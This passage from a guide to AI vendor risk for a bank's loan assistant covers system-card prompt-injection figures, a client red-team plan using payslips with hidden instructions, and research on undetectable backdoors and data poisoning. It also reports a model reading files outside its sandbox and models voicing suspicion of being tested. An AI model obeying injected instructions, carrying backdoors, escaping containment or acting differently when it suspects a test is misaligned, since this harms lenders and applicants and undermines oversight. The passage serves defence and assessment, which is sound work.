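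Smaller institutions could share the work of assessing vendors. In November 2026, three US trade groups for community banks and financial technology companies founded the Third-Party Assessments and Standards Council (T-PASC). National Law Review's *T-PASC Launches to Develop Common Standards for Bank Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) describes a plan in which a vendor would complete one assessment that many banks could use, and would repeat it after a material change in its business.

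If 200 banks each spend 60 hours examining the same supplier, they spend 12,000 hours in total, much of it on the same questions. A single shared assessment could take 1,000 hours, far more than any one bank could spend alone, and each bank could then spend 15 hours on its own set-up. The total would be 4,000 hours, two-thirds less, and the banks would learn more about the supplier.

The FDIC and the association of state bank supervisors support T-PASC and will send observers, but they won't write its standards or certify vendors. National Law Review's *FDIC and State Banking Regulators Announce Support for T-PASC Initiative* (2026) adds that banks will still have to make their own decisions about contracts and integration.

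If the shared assessment misses a flaw, all 200 banks miss it, whereas one of 200 separate reviews might have found it. Another danger is that two of the three founding groups represent technology companies, which want fewer questionnaires and may prefer standards that are easy to meet. T-PASC still has to write those standards. For AI products, the bank should check whether they cover attacks on the assembled system or only the vendor's general security.

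### When the client is a government

The US government also buys AI, and it has far more bargaining power than a bank. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, requires agencies to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Agencies should also avoid becoming dependent on one vendor, monitor what they buy, and require notice before a vendor adds new AI features. A second memorandum, issued in December 2025, requires agencies that buy language models to obtain documents including the vendor's acceptable use policy and a model or system card.

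These purchasing rules do not cover AI in national security systems, and the most serious dispute between the government and an AI vendor arose at the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a vendor from contracts on security grounds.

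On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority agreed with the government that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled against the government on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

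The two rulings can be reconciled, because a vendor's control over its product can be a real risk even when a government acts against that vendor for an unlawful reason.

The government's concern has a sound technical basis. A developer that serves its model over the internet can replace it, add filters or cut off access, and the client may not notice a small change. An army needs to know before it relies on the model in an operation whether the vendor objects to that use. The client can remove much of this risk by running a fixed copy of the model on its own machines, but the copy will still contain whatever the developer trained into it, which black-box testing may not reveal.

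But every developer has this ability, including those that accept the Pentagon's terms. If the ability alone were enough, the government would have to treat all of them as supply-chain risks. To single out one vendor, it needs a reason to think that vendor is more likely to misuse its control. The government could point to Anthropic's open disagreement about military uses. Anthropic's defenders could reply that a vendor planning sabotage would be unlikely to announce its objections, and that a client who knows a vendor's limits before signing can choose another. If stating those limits leads to a designation, other vendors have a reason to hide theirs, and clients will know less about what they are buying.

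The bank has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its supplier can switch to a different model overnight, and the developer can change how the current one responds to hidden text. The bank should ask for notice of changes, time to test them, and a way to return to the previous version if the new one does worse. It should not insist on freezing the assistant, because the supplier and developer also make changes to fix weaknesses, and a frozen assistant would keep its known flaws.

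## What vendors disclose and how far a client can rely on it

The bank can't make sense of a notice that its assistant has changed unless it knows what the assistant was like before. It will get most of this information from documents vendors wrote about their own products.

| Document | What a client can learn from it | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| System card | How the model behaved in the developer's tests, including simulated attacks | The product that somebody else built on the model |
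| Security portal | The vendor's certificates, audit reports and policies on data and staff access | How the product responds to an attack such as prompt injection |
| Completed questionnaire | Which security measures the vendor claims to have | Whether those measures work |
| Component inventory | Which software and models the product contains, and in which versions | Whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in them |

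A security portal is a website where a vendor keeps its security documents, some of them open only to clients that sign a confidentiality agreement. The documents mostly describe the vendor as a company, so the bank has to check whether each one also covers the loan assistant.

Questionnaires take little effort, but a vendor can answer a loosely worded question truthfully and still mislead the client. If the bank asks, "Do you protect against prompt injection?", a supplier with even the weakest defence can say yes. It is better to ask when the supplier last ran a test, with which model, how many doctored payslips it tried, and how many of them changed the recommendation. A supplier that has never run such a test will find it much harder to mislead the bank with a truthful answer.

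An inventory, often called a bill of materials, is most useful when somebody discovers a flaw in a widely used piece of software. The bank can then search its suppliers' lists instead of writing to every supplier. For an AI product, the list should also include the models, any fine-tuning data, and the outside services the product calls. The supplier can't list what is inside a model it rents, so the model will appear as little more than a name and version number.

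### Reading a system card

Suppose the loan assistant runs on Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model, dated 1 September, also covers Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so the bank's security officer should first confirm that the supplier still uses 5.1. The card is more than 200 pages long, but the officer can start with the nine or so pages on prompt injection.

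Anthropic ran these tests on the final version of Fable 5.1, with the model reasoning before each answer, a feature customers can't switch off. Anthropic ran most of the card's tests itself, but for prompt injection it relied heavily on Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. Gray Swan built one set of tests with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. It also supplied Shade, a program that learns from experience to write better attacks.

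| Task | Attacks | Success without special safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, Gray Swan's benchmark | 1,804 attacks that worked across several models | 0.1% after one attempt, 1.0% after 15 | Not reported |
| Coding, older Shade attacker | 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 scenarios |
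| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios |
| Browsing the web | 10 attempts in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | None |

The same model therefore has a failure rate of 0.07% or 57%, depending on the task and the attacker. Anthropic considers the stronger Shade attacker much more dangerous than a real one, because it practised on the same scenarios that Anthropic then used for the test. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. This argument is fair for a single loan applicant, who sends one payslip and sees only the bank's decision, but weaker for a fraud ring that submits hundreds of applications and learns from the results.

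The difference between attempts and scenarios matters for the same reason. The older Shade attacker succeeded in only 9% of its attempts but eventually succeeded in 31 of 40 scenarios. The bank should use the attempt figure when considering an opportunistic attacker and the scenario figure when considering a persistent one.

The officer also has to decide which column applies. The special safeguards are mainly "probes", which inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. In the browsing test, Anthropic added a second filter that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic runs the probes in many of its own products, but the loan assistant is another company's product and reaches the model through a host. The bank should assume that the probes don't run on its traffic until the supplier shows that they do.

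### The other model behind the assistant

When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as risky cybersecurity work, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable despite this result, because the filter decided which requests it received and may have diverted the most dangerous ones. In Gray Swan's broader benchmark, attacks succeeded about equally often whichever model answered, with rates of 0.06% for the older model and 0.07% for Fable 5.1.

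An ordinary payslip is unlikely to set off a cybersecurity filter, but an attacker could add text about hacking to one to try to reach the older model. The supplier should test whether this works. It should also list Opus 4.8 in its component inventory, along with Opus 5, which takes over some biology requests. An inventory that named only Fable 5.1 would omit the model that answered most requests in both coding tests.

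### Does any of this match the bank's use?

None of the tests involves a loan application. The closest are the tool-use scenarios in Gray Swan's benchmark, in which the model, like the assistant, reads material and looks things up. In these scenarios, attackers try to make the model do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or moving money. No attack succeeded within 15 attempts. Copying another customer's income into a summary would also leak private data, so the result is somewhat reassuring.

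An instruction in a payslip to recommend approval is different, because the attack needs no tool. It succeeds if the model writes a slightly more favourable recommendation, and the card doesn't report how often this happens. The bank's matrix makes the developer accountable for showing how often the model follows instructions hidden in documents. The officer could mark that row as partly answered for leaks and unanswered for recommendations, and ask the supplier for the missing evidence.

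The card is more believable because it includes bad news. Anthropic published the 57% figure and acknowledged that outside evaluators, not its own tests, had caught several recent incidents, including one in which the model read files outside the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic also reported that earlier cards had labelled some results "without thinking" when the models were using their reasoning. Gray Swan found the error, which no client could have noticed by reading the cards.

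A careful test can still be a poor guide to the product on sale. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the 5.2 models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the outside evaluator METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the model Anthropic released. That difference probably matters little to a lender, but the officer should always check whether the supplier uses the tested version.

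### Comparing one card with another

A bank choosing between two assistants will rarely find comparable figures in the cards for their models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Claude Opus 5 a failure rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the September card, the same model's rate is 4.8%. By then, Anthropic was reporting on a larger set of attacks, so the higher figure doesn't mean the model got worse.

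Developers also measure different things. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in a single section, on known attacks against connectors, which link the model to other services. OpenAI gave a robustness score, where higher is better, while Anthropic gives the attacker's success rate, where lower is better. A 98% robustness score and a 2% attack success rate could describe equal performance, or the 98% could come from much easier attacks. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against a fixed list of known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

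A developer may also apply one model's results to another product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats most of the GPT-5.5 safety results as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computing power working in parallel. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could matter. This is reasonable, but a client that bought Pro should ask which results came from Pro.

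The developer's smaller models need their own figures. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 resists prompt injection less well than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. A supplier might advertise that its assistant uses Opus but have a cheaper model sort the incoming documents, and that model would be the first to read the doctored payslip.

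Even the same model can come with different safeguards, depending on when the supplier opened its account. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes a safeguard that stops customers from editing the model's earlier context, which applies only to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026. This particular safeguard protects Anthropic against copying and does little for a bank.

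When a vendor publishes many figures, a supplier can easily quote them selectively. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding test, so a supplier that uses the model could truthfully advertise an attack success rate of zero. But when the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

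Marketing also tends to drop qualifications. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), calls the model more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published the same day, reports that the model performed similarly or better on every prompt injection test. The difference in wording is small, but the model may have performed only similarly to Opus 5 on the one test that resembles the client's use.

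### How much the industry discloses

Anthropic publishes more about prompt injection than most vendors, so its card makes vendor disclosure look better than it usually is. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed some indicators and added companies between the two editions, so the same companies did not necessarily become a third less open. The score also covers subjects such as training data and computing power, so a developer could score well while disclosing little about attacks.

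*The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers finished agents, which are closer to what the bank buys. It examined 30 of them, using public information and correspondence with the developers, and found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 and no information about outside testing for 23. Some of those developers may have run good tests and kept the results private. A client can't distinguish them from developers that ran none, which is Akerlof's lemons problem again.

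### Choosing a channel

Some information is too sensitive to publish, but there are other ways to share it. Schnurr proposes three channels, which could work like this for the loan assistant:

| Channel | Suitable information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public document | General facts that are not sensitive | The model's purpose, and the version the document covers |
| Confidential exchange | Test methods, performance, and anything specific to one client | How often the model obeys text hidden in scanned payslips |
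| Authority or trusted third party | Vulnerabilities, internal procedures, sources of data | Whether the developer has closed a known way around its filter |

The boundary between what vendors publish and what they share in confidence can move. Schnurr would usually share performance figures in confidence, but Anthropic publishes many of its own. A developer that can safely publish a figure should do so, because a public document also reaches small clients that lack the bargaining power to get a confidentiality agreement.

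In the third channel, the developer shows its evidence to a checker, who tells clients only the result. The result has to be detailed enough to use, since the bank would learn almost nothing from "passed". The checker could name the model version, the kinds of attack, the date and the number of serious weaknesses still open, without describing those weaknesses. If clients can protect themselves, the checker should also tell them how.

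EU law doesn't fully fit this channel, because Article 25(4) concerns informing the provider of the high-risk system. Schnurr thinks contracts could allow for a private checker, since the checker's assurance still reaches the provider. Sending the information to a regulator instead would change who it is owed to, so the developer would need official guidance before relying on that option.

### What to send unasked and what to request

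A client can't ask about something it has no reason to suspect. Schnurr therefore recommends that vendors volunteer news of changes to a model, newly found vulnerabilities and available fixes. These disclosures should include incidents at other clients that use the same component. The bank, for example, wouldn't otherwise know to ask whether attackers had tricked another lender's assistant with a particular kind of file.

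The client should request any information that depends on how it uses the system. EU law already makes a similar division between the instructions for use, which the bank receives without asking, and the answers a developer gives on request.

Precise requests are harder to refuse. Schnurr argues that Article 25(4) should cover only information that the provider needs for a specific duty under the Act, and that many vague questions would delay the answers to good ones. A supplier that asks for "your security documentation" may get only a link to the developer's portal. It could write instead: "Our system reads uploaded payslips. To comply with Article 15, we need the success rate of instructions hidden in PDF files, for the version we use, with and without your probes."

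The supplier should also ask early whether the model's developer or host keeps logs and how to get them. A company that calls a model through an API usually can't see these logs, and if an attack succeeds, they may be the only evidence of what the model received.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

Vendors often argue that detailed disclosure helps attackers. The argument is serious for AI models because thousands of clients may share one weakness and the developer may have no complete fix. Schnurr accepts that information about robustness and security is particularly sensitive for this reason.

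But a vendor can publish its failure rate without publishing the attacks, as Anthropic did when it reported how often thousands of attacks succeeded. Criminals can also buy access to most models and test attacks themselves, so keeping the rate secret mainly disadvantages clients that lack the skill to measure it.

The case for secrecy is stronger for details that attackers would struggle to discover. An attacker who reads the Fable 5.1 card learns that some requests go to an older model, and that this model was the weak point in the coding tests. But the application supplier can use the same facts to test for the problem, and a determined attacker might have noticed the switch anyway. On balance, Anthropic was right to publish them. There is a stronger case for withholding the exact wording that gets past a filter, because an attacker could use it immediately, while most clients could only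 wait for a fix.

Secrecy also protects a vendor's reputation, which a client has no reason to value. VentureBeat's article on the cards led with the finding that attackers could hijack Anthropic's browser agent 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged. The figure, for Claude Opus 4.8, came from Anthropic's own card, which also reported a rate of 0.5% with safeguards. A developer that published nothing could not have drawn that coverage. If buyers also punish a bad figure more than a missing one, vendors will leave figures out.

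### Signs of a weak disclosure

The bank's officer can look for these problems in any vendor's documents:

- The vendor doesn't name the exact version it tested, or give a date.
- It describes its defences but gives no failure rate, or gives a rate without the number and kind of attacks.
- It offers tests of the model as tests of the product. The application supplier might send the Fable 5.1 card when the bank asks about the lookup tool, which Anthropic has never seen.
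- It reports results only with safeguards that the client won't have.
- It shows a certificate without stating which services the certificate covers.
- Everything went well. A vendor that attacked its own product seriously will usually have found something.

A weak document doesn't prove that the product is insecure, since a small supplier may have tested the product well but described the tests badly. The officer should ask for the missing facts once, in writing. If the supplier still can't say which model version it tested or how many attacks it tried, the bank should leave that row of its matrix empty and plan to run the test itself.

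## What a client can test for itself

The bank can find out whether a doctored payslip fools its assistant by submitting some, without access to the model's weights or the supplier's code. This test covers the model, the supplier's filter, the lookup tool and the bank's permissions together, which none of the vendors' own tests do.

### A test plan

The bank should first decide what must never happen. "Check that the assistant is secure" gives a tester nothing to count, so the plan needs events that a person or a program can recognise:

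| What must never happen | How the test detects it |
|---|---|
| Another customer's data appears in a summary | Every invented customer has a unique income and address, and a program searches for them |
| The lookup tool opens another customer's file | The tool's log lists every file it opened |
| Hidden text turns "decline" into "approve" | Testers submit the same application with and without the text |
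| Data leaves the bank | Outgoing connections lead to a dummy server that the testers watch |

The third row needs a baseline, because a language model can answer the same question differently when asked again. Suppose the assistant switches from "decline" to "approve" in 2% of cases when testers resubmit a clean application, and in 5% when they add hidden text. The hidden text then accounts for only about three of those five percentage points.

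Next, the bank lists every place where outsiders' text reaches the model. Payslips and bank statements are obvious. It is easier to miss file names, the box where applicants explain the loan's purpose, and staff notes that quote customers' emails. Payment references need particular care, because anyone who knows an applicant's account number can send one cent with a message attached, and the assistant will then read that message as part of the applicant's statement.

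The testers work in a copy of the live environment, with the same model version, filter and settings but invented customers. The permissions must match exactly. If the live account can open every customer's file and the test account can open only ten, the test may miss the worst leak. Attacking the live system would avoid this problem, but a successful attack would be a real data breach.

In the copy, the testers vary the wording, language, position and file type of the hidden text, and build on anything that nearly works. For each attempt they record the document, the date, the model version and the result. They also need the total number of attempts, because the client should respond very differently to three successes in 30 than to three in 3,000.

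When an attack works, the bank should fix permissions before prompts. Suppose the assistant copies another customer's income into a summary. If the bank restricts the tool's account to the current applicant's file, the database will reject requests for other customers' data whatever the model writes. The supplier could also instruct the model to ignore commands in documents, but this would only make the attack less likely to succeed.

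Permissions can't stop hidden text in an application from improving the recommendation. The loan officer is the last defence against this, so the bank should mix some doctored applications into the officers' work, block any payout on them, and count how many the officers catch. This test may also show whether the bank is following its vendors' rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to meaningfully review a credit recommendation before anyone acts on it, and requires the lender to tell the applicant that AI was involved.

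After the fixes, the bank tests again with attacks that the supplier has not seen. If the supplier adjusted its filter to block the first 300 payslips, the filter will block them again even if it only recognises their wording. Keeping the results also lets the bank compare later versions of the assistant.

### Permission to attack

A client that attacks its own AI system may break the model developer's rules. Anthropic forbids deliberately getting around its products' safeguards without prior authorisation, and gives jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) and prompt injection as examples. Its policy allows security testing of systems that the tester owns or operates, but that exception is in the section on breaking into computers and networks, so the bank shouldn't assume it covers prompt injection. The policy applies to the end users of products built on Claude, so the bank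 can't ignore it even though the bank has no contract with Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". They permit model evaluation and benchmarking, but this permission appears in a passage about using OpenAI's models to train other models, so it may not cover attacks. OpenAI can grant exceptions case by case. The June 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* also barred customers from bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations".

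Even if the application supplier and the model vendor are happy for a bank to test how its assistant handles payslips, a monitoring system may not be able to distinguish the bank's testers from criminals. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic may suspend a customer's access if one of that customer's users breaks the usage policy. If the supplier bought the model directly from Anthropic, the bank's test could therefore get the supplier suspended, which would shut down the assistant at every lender that uses it.

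The same terms make the customer responsible for evaluating whether the model's output suits the customer's purpose. If the system reads strangers' documents, the customer can hardly do that without testing it on some hostile ones. Developers should therefore give standing permission for tests like the bank's, limited to the customer's own set-up and invented data. Until they do, the bank needs written permission, preferably in the contract, from the supplier, the developer and the host before it starts testing.

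### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the bank submits 300 doctored payslips and none succeeds. If each attempt had a probability p of success, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the bank can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is no higher than about 1%. When no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit.

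Even a 1% attack success rate is a risk, because an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Clean attempts | Highest plausible success rate per attempt (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Nearly 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

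These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. The test is still useful if one attempt in 300 succeeds, because the limit rises only from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and testers can easily break that assumption. If they write 30 different hidden instructions and put each one into ten payslips, they have 300 documents. But if success depends only on the wording, they have made just 30 independent attempts, and up to 10% of similar wordings might work. The limit also applies only to the kinds of attack the bank tried. A fixed set of tests understates the danger from a persistent attacker, who can learn from each failure and change the next attempt.

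A program can submit 3,000 applications, but loan officers can't read that many on top of their work. The bank can therefore run a large number of tests on the filter and the model together, and give officers only a sample of the wrong recommendations. Even 300 attempts can reveal a serious problem. In the earlier example, the filter missed 10% of hidden instructions. If the model followed 5% of those, the testers would expect one or two successes in 300 attempts, but if it followed 40%, they would expect 12.

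The bank can also limit how many times an attacker can try. At a success rate of 1%, someone who can submit only five applications has about a 5% chance of getting one through. Limiting repeat applications may therefore cost less than improving the filter again, though a fraud ring with many identities could get around the limit.

### What each level of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made an early case that auditors need more than a model's outputs. A model accepts far too many inputs for anyone to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They often miss failures, such as backdoors, that only appear with an unusual input. Testers can prove that a failure exists by finding one, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove that none exists.

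The four groups of risk (the vendor's own security, the model, the integration and daily use) become visible at different levels of access:

| Access | What a tester can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Attacks that work on the assembled assistant | The vendor's own security, most backdoors, and any excess permission that no test happened to use |
| Logs and settings as well | Which files the tool opened, which model answered, what the permissions allow, how officers use the results | The vendor's own security and most causes inside the model |
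| Weights as well | Stronger attacks, abilities that the model normally conceals, traces of some backdoors | How the developer trained the model, and the vendor's own security |
| Training records as well | Suspicious data, shortcuts in training, problems the developer already knew about | The vendor's security outside training, and some deliberately hidden backdoors |

Logs are probably the most valuable addition for the bank. Suppose a doctored payslip makes the lookup tool open another customer's file, but the assistant writes an ordinary summary. A tester who sees only the summary will record a safe result. With the logs, the tester can see that the attack partly worked, and a differently worded attack might get the data into the summary.

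With access to the weights, a tester can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for an attack. Without them, the tester has to rely on cruder searches. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, were found by searching an open model and then reused. The bank's testers could borrow attacks in the same way. Auditors can also examine weights without taking a copy, either through a restricted interface or at the developer's offices.

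Output tests are still necessary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the system being audited. A tester who had the weights but no access to the bank's assistant could learn a great deal about the model but nothing about the lookup tool.

The bank can get the model's outputs, its own logs and settings, and perhaps some of the supplier's logs. These are enough to test the integration and daily use well, but they are much less useful for testing the model itself. Recent theoretical work suggests that for some weaknesses, even having the model's weights would not help.

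### Backdoors that a buyer can't find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier, a program that approves or rejects applications. The classifier is accurate, but the firm keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can work out a tiny change to any application, such as different final digits in the amount requested, that will get the loan approved. It could then sell this service to applicants.

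Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier. A buyer who can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier behaves differently from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does much of internet security.

For certain simple types of model, including some networks with only one layer between input and output, they proved a stronger result, that a buyer can have all the weights and the training data and still be unable to tell that the model has a backdoor. This assumes that no efficient method can solve certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this guarantee is stronger because a tester with the weights can run every check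 that a black-box tester can, and many more.

In the stronger case, the trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so a client who received the data and the finished model still could not detect the fraud. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly, with proof that the trainer used them. This might work for a client that only rents computing power to run a standard procedure. It is much harder when the vendor also supplies the expertise, as model developers do.

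Two papers from 2026 extend the result to models closer to those in use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) hid backdoors in pretrained image classifiers. On one standard set of images, the attack worked more than 93% of the time. Across all their experiments, three existing detection methods did little better than guessing. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor in only some cases. The proof again assumes that a particular mathematical problem is hard to solve.

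A backdoor is most worrying when a stranger alters someone else's model and uploads it to a sharing site. A client can detect the change by comparing the file's hash with the one the original developer published, but this doesn't help if the developer planted the backdoor.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) show how a trainer can plant a backdoor in a network of many layers, provided the first layer is random and fixed and the rest meet certain conditions. Even with unlimited computing power, a tester would have little chance of distinguishing the altered model from an honestly trained one. The backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output, which nobody else can feasibly do under standard cryptographic assumptions. They also note that one of the 2022 backdoors gave its owner less power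 than an outsider could get without the key.

These white-box proofs do not cover the large language model behind the loan assistant. Other researchers have extended the 2022 work to language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues call the method far from practical. These limits help the bank little, because it has only black-box access to the model. The black-box proof covers all classifiers, and an assistant that recommends "approve" or "decline" is in effect a classifier.

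A client may still be able to remove a backdoor that it can't find. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that query the suspect model on many randomised inputs and combine the answers into a clean one. The client doesn't need access to the weights, but the methods work only if the correct answers roughly follow certain mathematical patterns, such as a linear formula. A simple credit score might meet this condition, but a written assessment of somebody's payslips almost certainly doesn't.

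### Poisoned training data

Outsiders can also plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested how many documents this takes (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A poisoned model would write normally until the phrase appeared, and then produce gibberish.

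A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If the number is roughly constant, an attacker has more places to hide the same few documents in a larger collection of data.

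Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and teaching a model to favour certain loan applicants might take more documents. The largest model tested was also small by commercial standards. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a similar backdoor, but did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) offers some evidence that this later training helps. Its experiments used text inserted into public discussions to make models prefer one answer over another. After training to follow instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. But these models were smaller still, and a general preference may fade more easily than a backdoor that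 only a rare phrase triggers.

Backdoors planted through poisoned data are also easier for a defender to investigate than those planted by a dishonest trainer. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studied backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, meaning the answers the model learns to give. Kaneko proved that a defender can reconstruct the rule that triggers such a backdoor, essentially by repeating the attacker's training, if the defender has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that set off the backdoor. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory. The proof doesn't cover how to find the examples, which may be hard.

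The bank has neither the weights nor the examples. Its 3,000 clean payslips put an upper limit on how often attacks like those it tried succeed, but they give it almost no information about a phrase it never thought to include. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 billion billion five-word phrases.

The developer can do better because it can intervene before and during training. It can check where documents came from, restrict who may change them, and control how its systems generate random numbers. It can also plant a few hundred harmless poisoned documents and see whether its filters catch them. An outside assessor can verify this work only by seeing the training process, since a finished model may contain no evidence that anyone can feasibly find.

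The bank should set up the assistant assuming the model might have a backdoor. If the assistant's account can open only the current applicant's file, a secret phrase that triggers the backdoor can't make it fetch anyone else's. If officers check the stated income against the payslip before they approve a loan, the phrase may produce a glowing recommendation but won't be enough to get the money.

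## Audits, certificates and independent assessors

An outside assessor can examine the supplier's internal security and the developer's training process, which the bank's own tests can't examine. Many clients can use the same examination, which spreads the cost as in the 500-client example. The assessor can also act as the trusted third party that sees a vendor's secrets and tells clients only the result.

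The bank then relies on an examination it didn't see, so it needs to know what the assessor examined, when, and who chose and paid the assessor.

### What the common certificates attest

Most of these examinations concern "controls", which are security measures such as requiring a second engineer to approve every code change.

| Instrument | What the assessor attests | Period | What it omits for AI |
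|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | The vendor designed suitable controls | One date | Whether the controls work, and how the model responds to attacks |
| SOC 2 Type II | The controls were suitable and worked | A past period, usually 3 to 12 months | Attacks on the model, unless the vendor listed a control against them |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The company manages its information security risks as the standard requires | Three years, with yearly checks | Whether any particular product is secure |
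| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company manages its AI systems as the standard requires | Three years, with yearly checks | How often a model or product fails |
| AI Controls Matrix | Depends on the level of assessment | Depends on the level | Often, any outside test of the individual controls |

Accounting firms write SOC 2 reports, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the vendor decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of its processing. The vendor also describes its own system and chooses the controls it will use to meet the criteria. Two vendors can therefore both have clean reports even though only one addresses prompt injection.

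For ISO/IEC 27001, a certification company examines how a business identifies its security risks, chooses controls and corrects failures. The standard lists 93 possible controls, and the business must explain in a "statement of applicability" which ones it uses. The bank should ask for this statement and read the scope on the certificate, because a genuine certificate may cover only the supplier's customer support office and nothing relevant to the loan assistant.

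ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, takes the same approach to AI. It requires a business to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their effects on people, and manage its data and suppliers. The certifier checks that the supplier has a process for testing the assistant and reviews some of the records, but doesn't test the assistant with a payslip that contains hidden instructions. A supplier whose assistant follows 10% of hidden instructions could keep its certificate if it measured the problem, recorded it and had a manager accept the risk.

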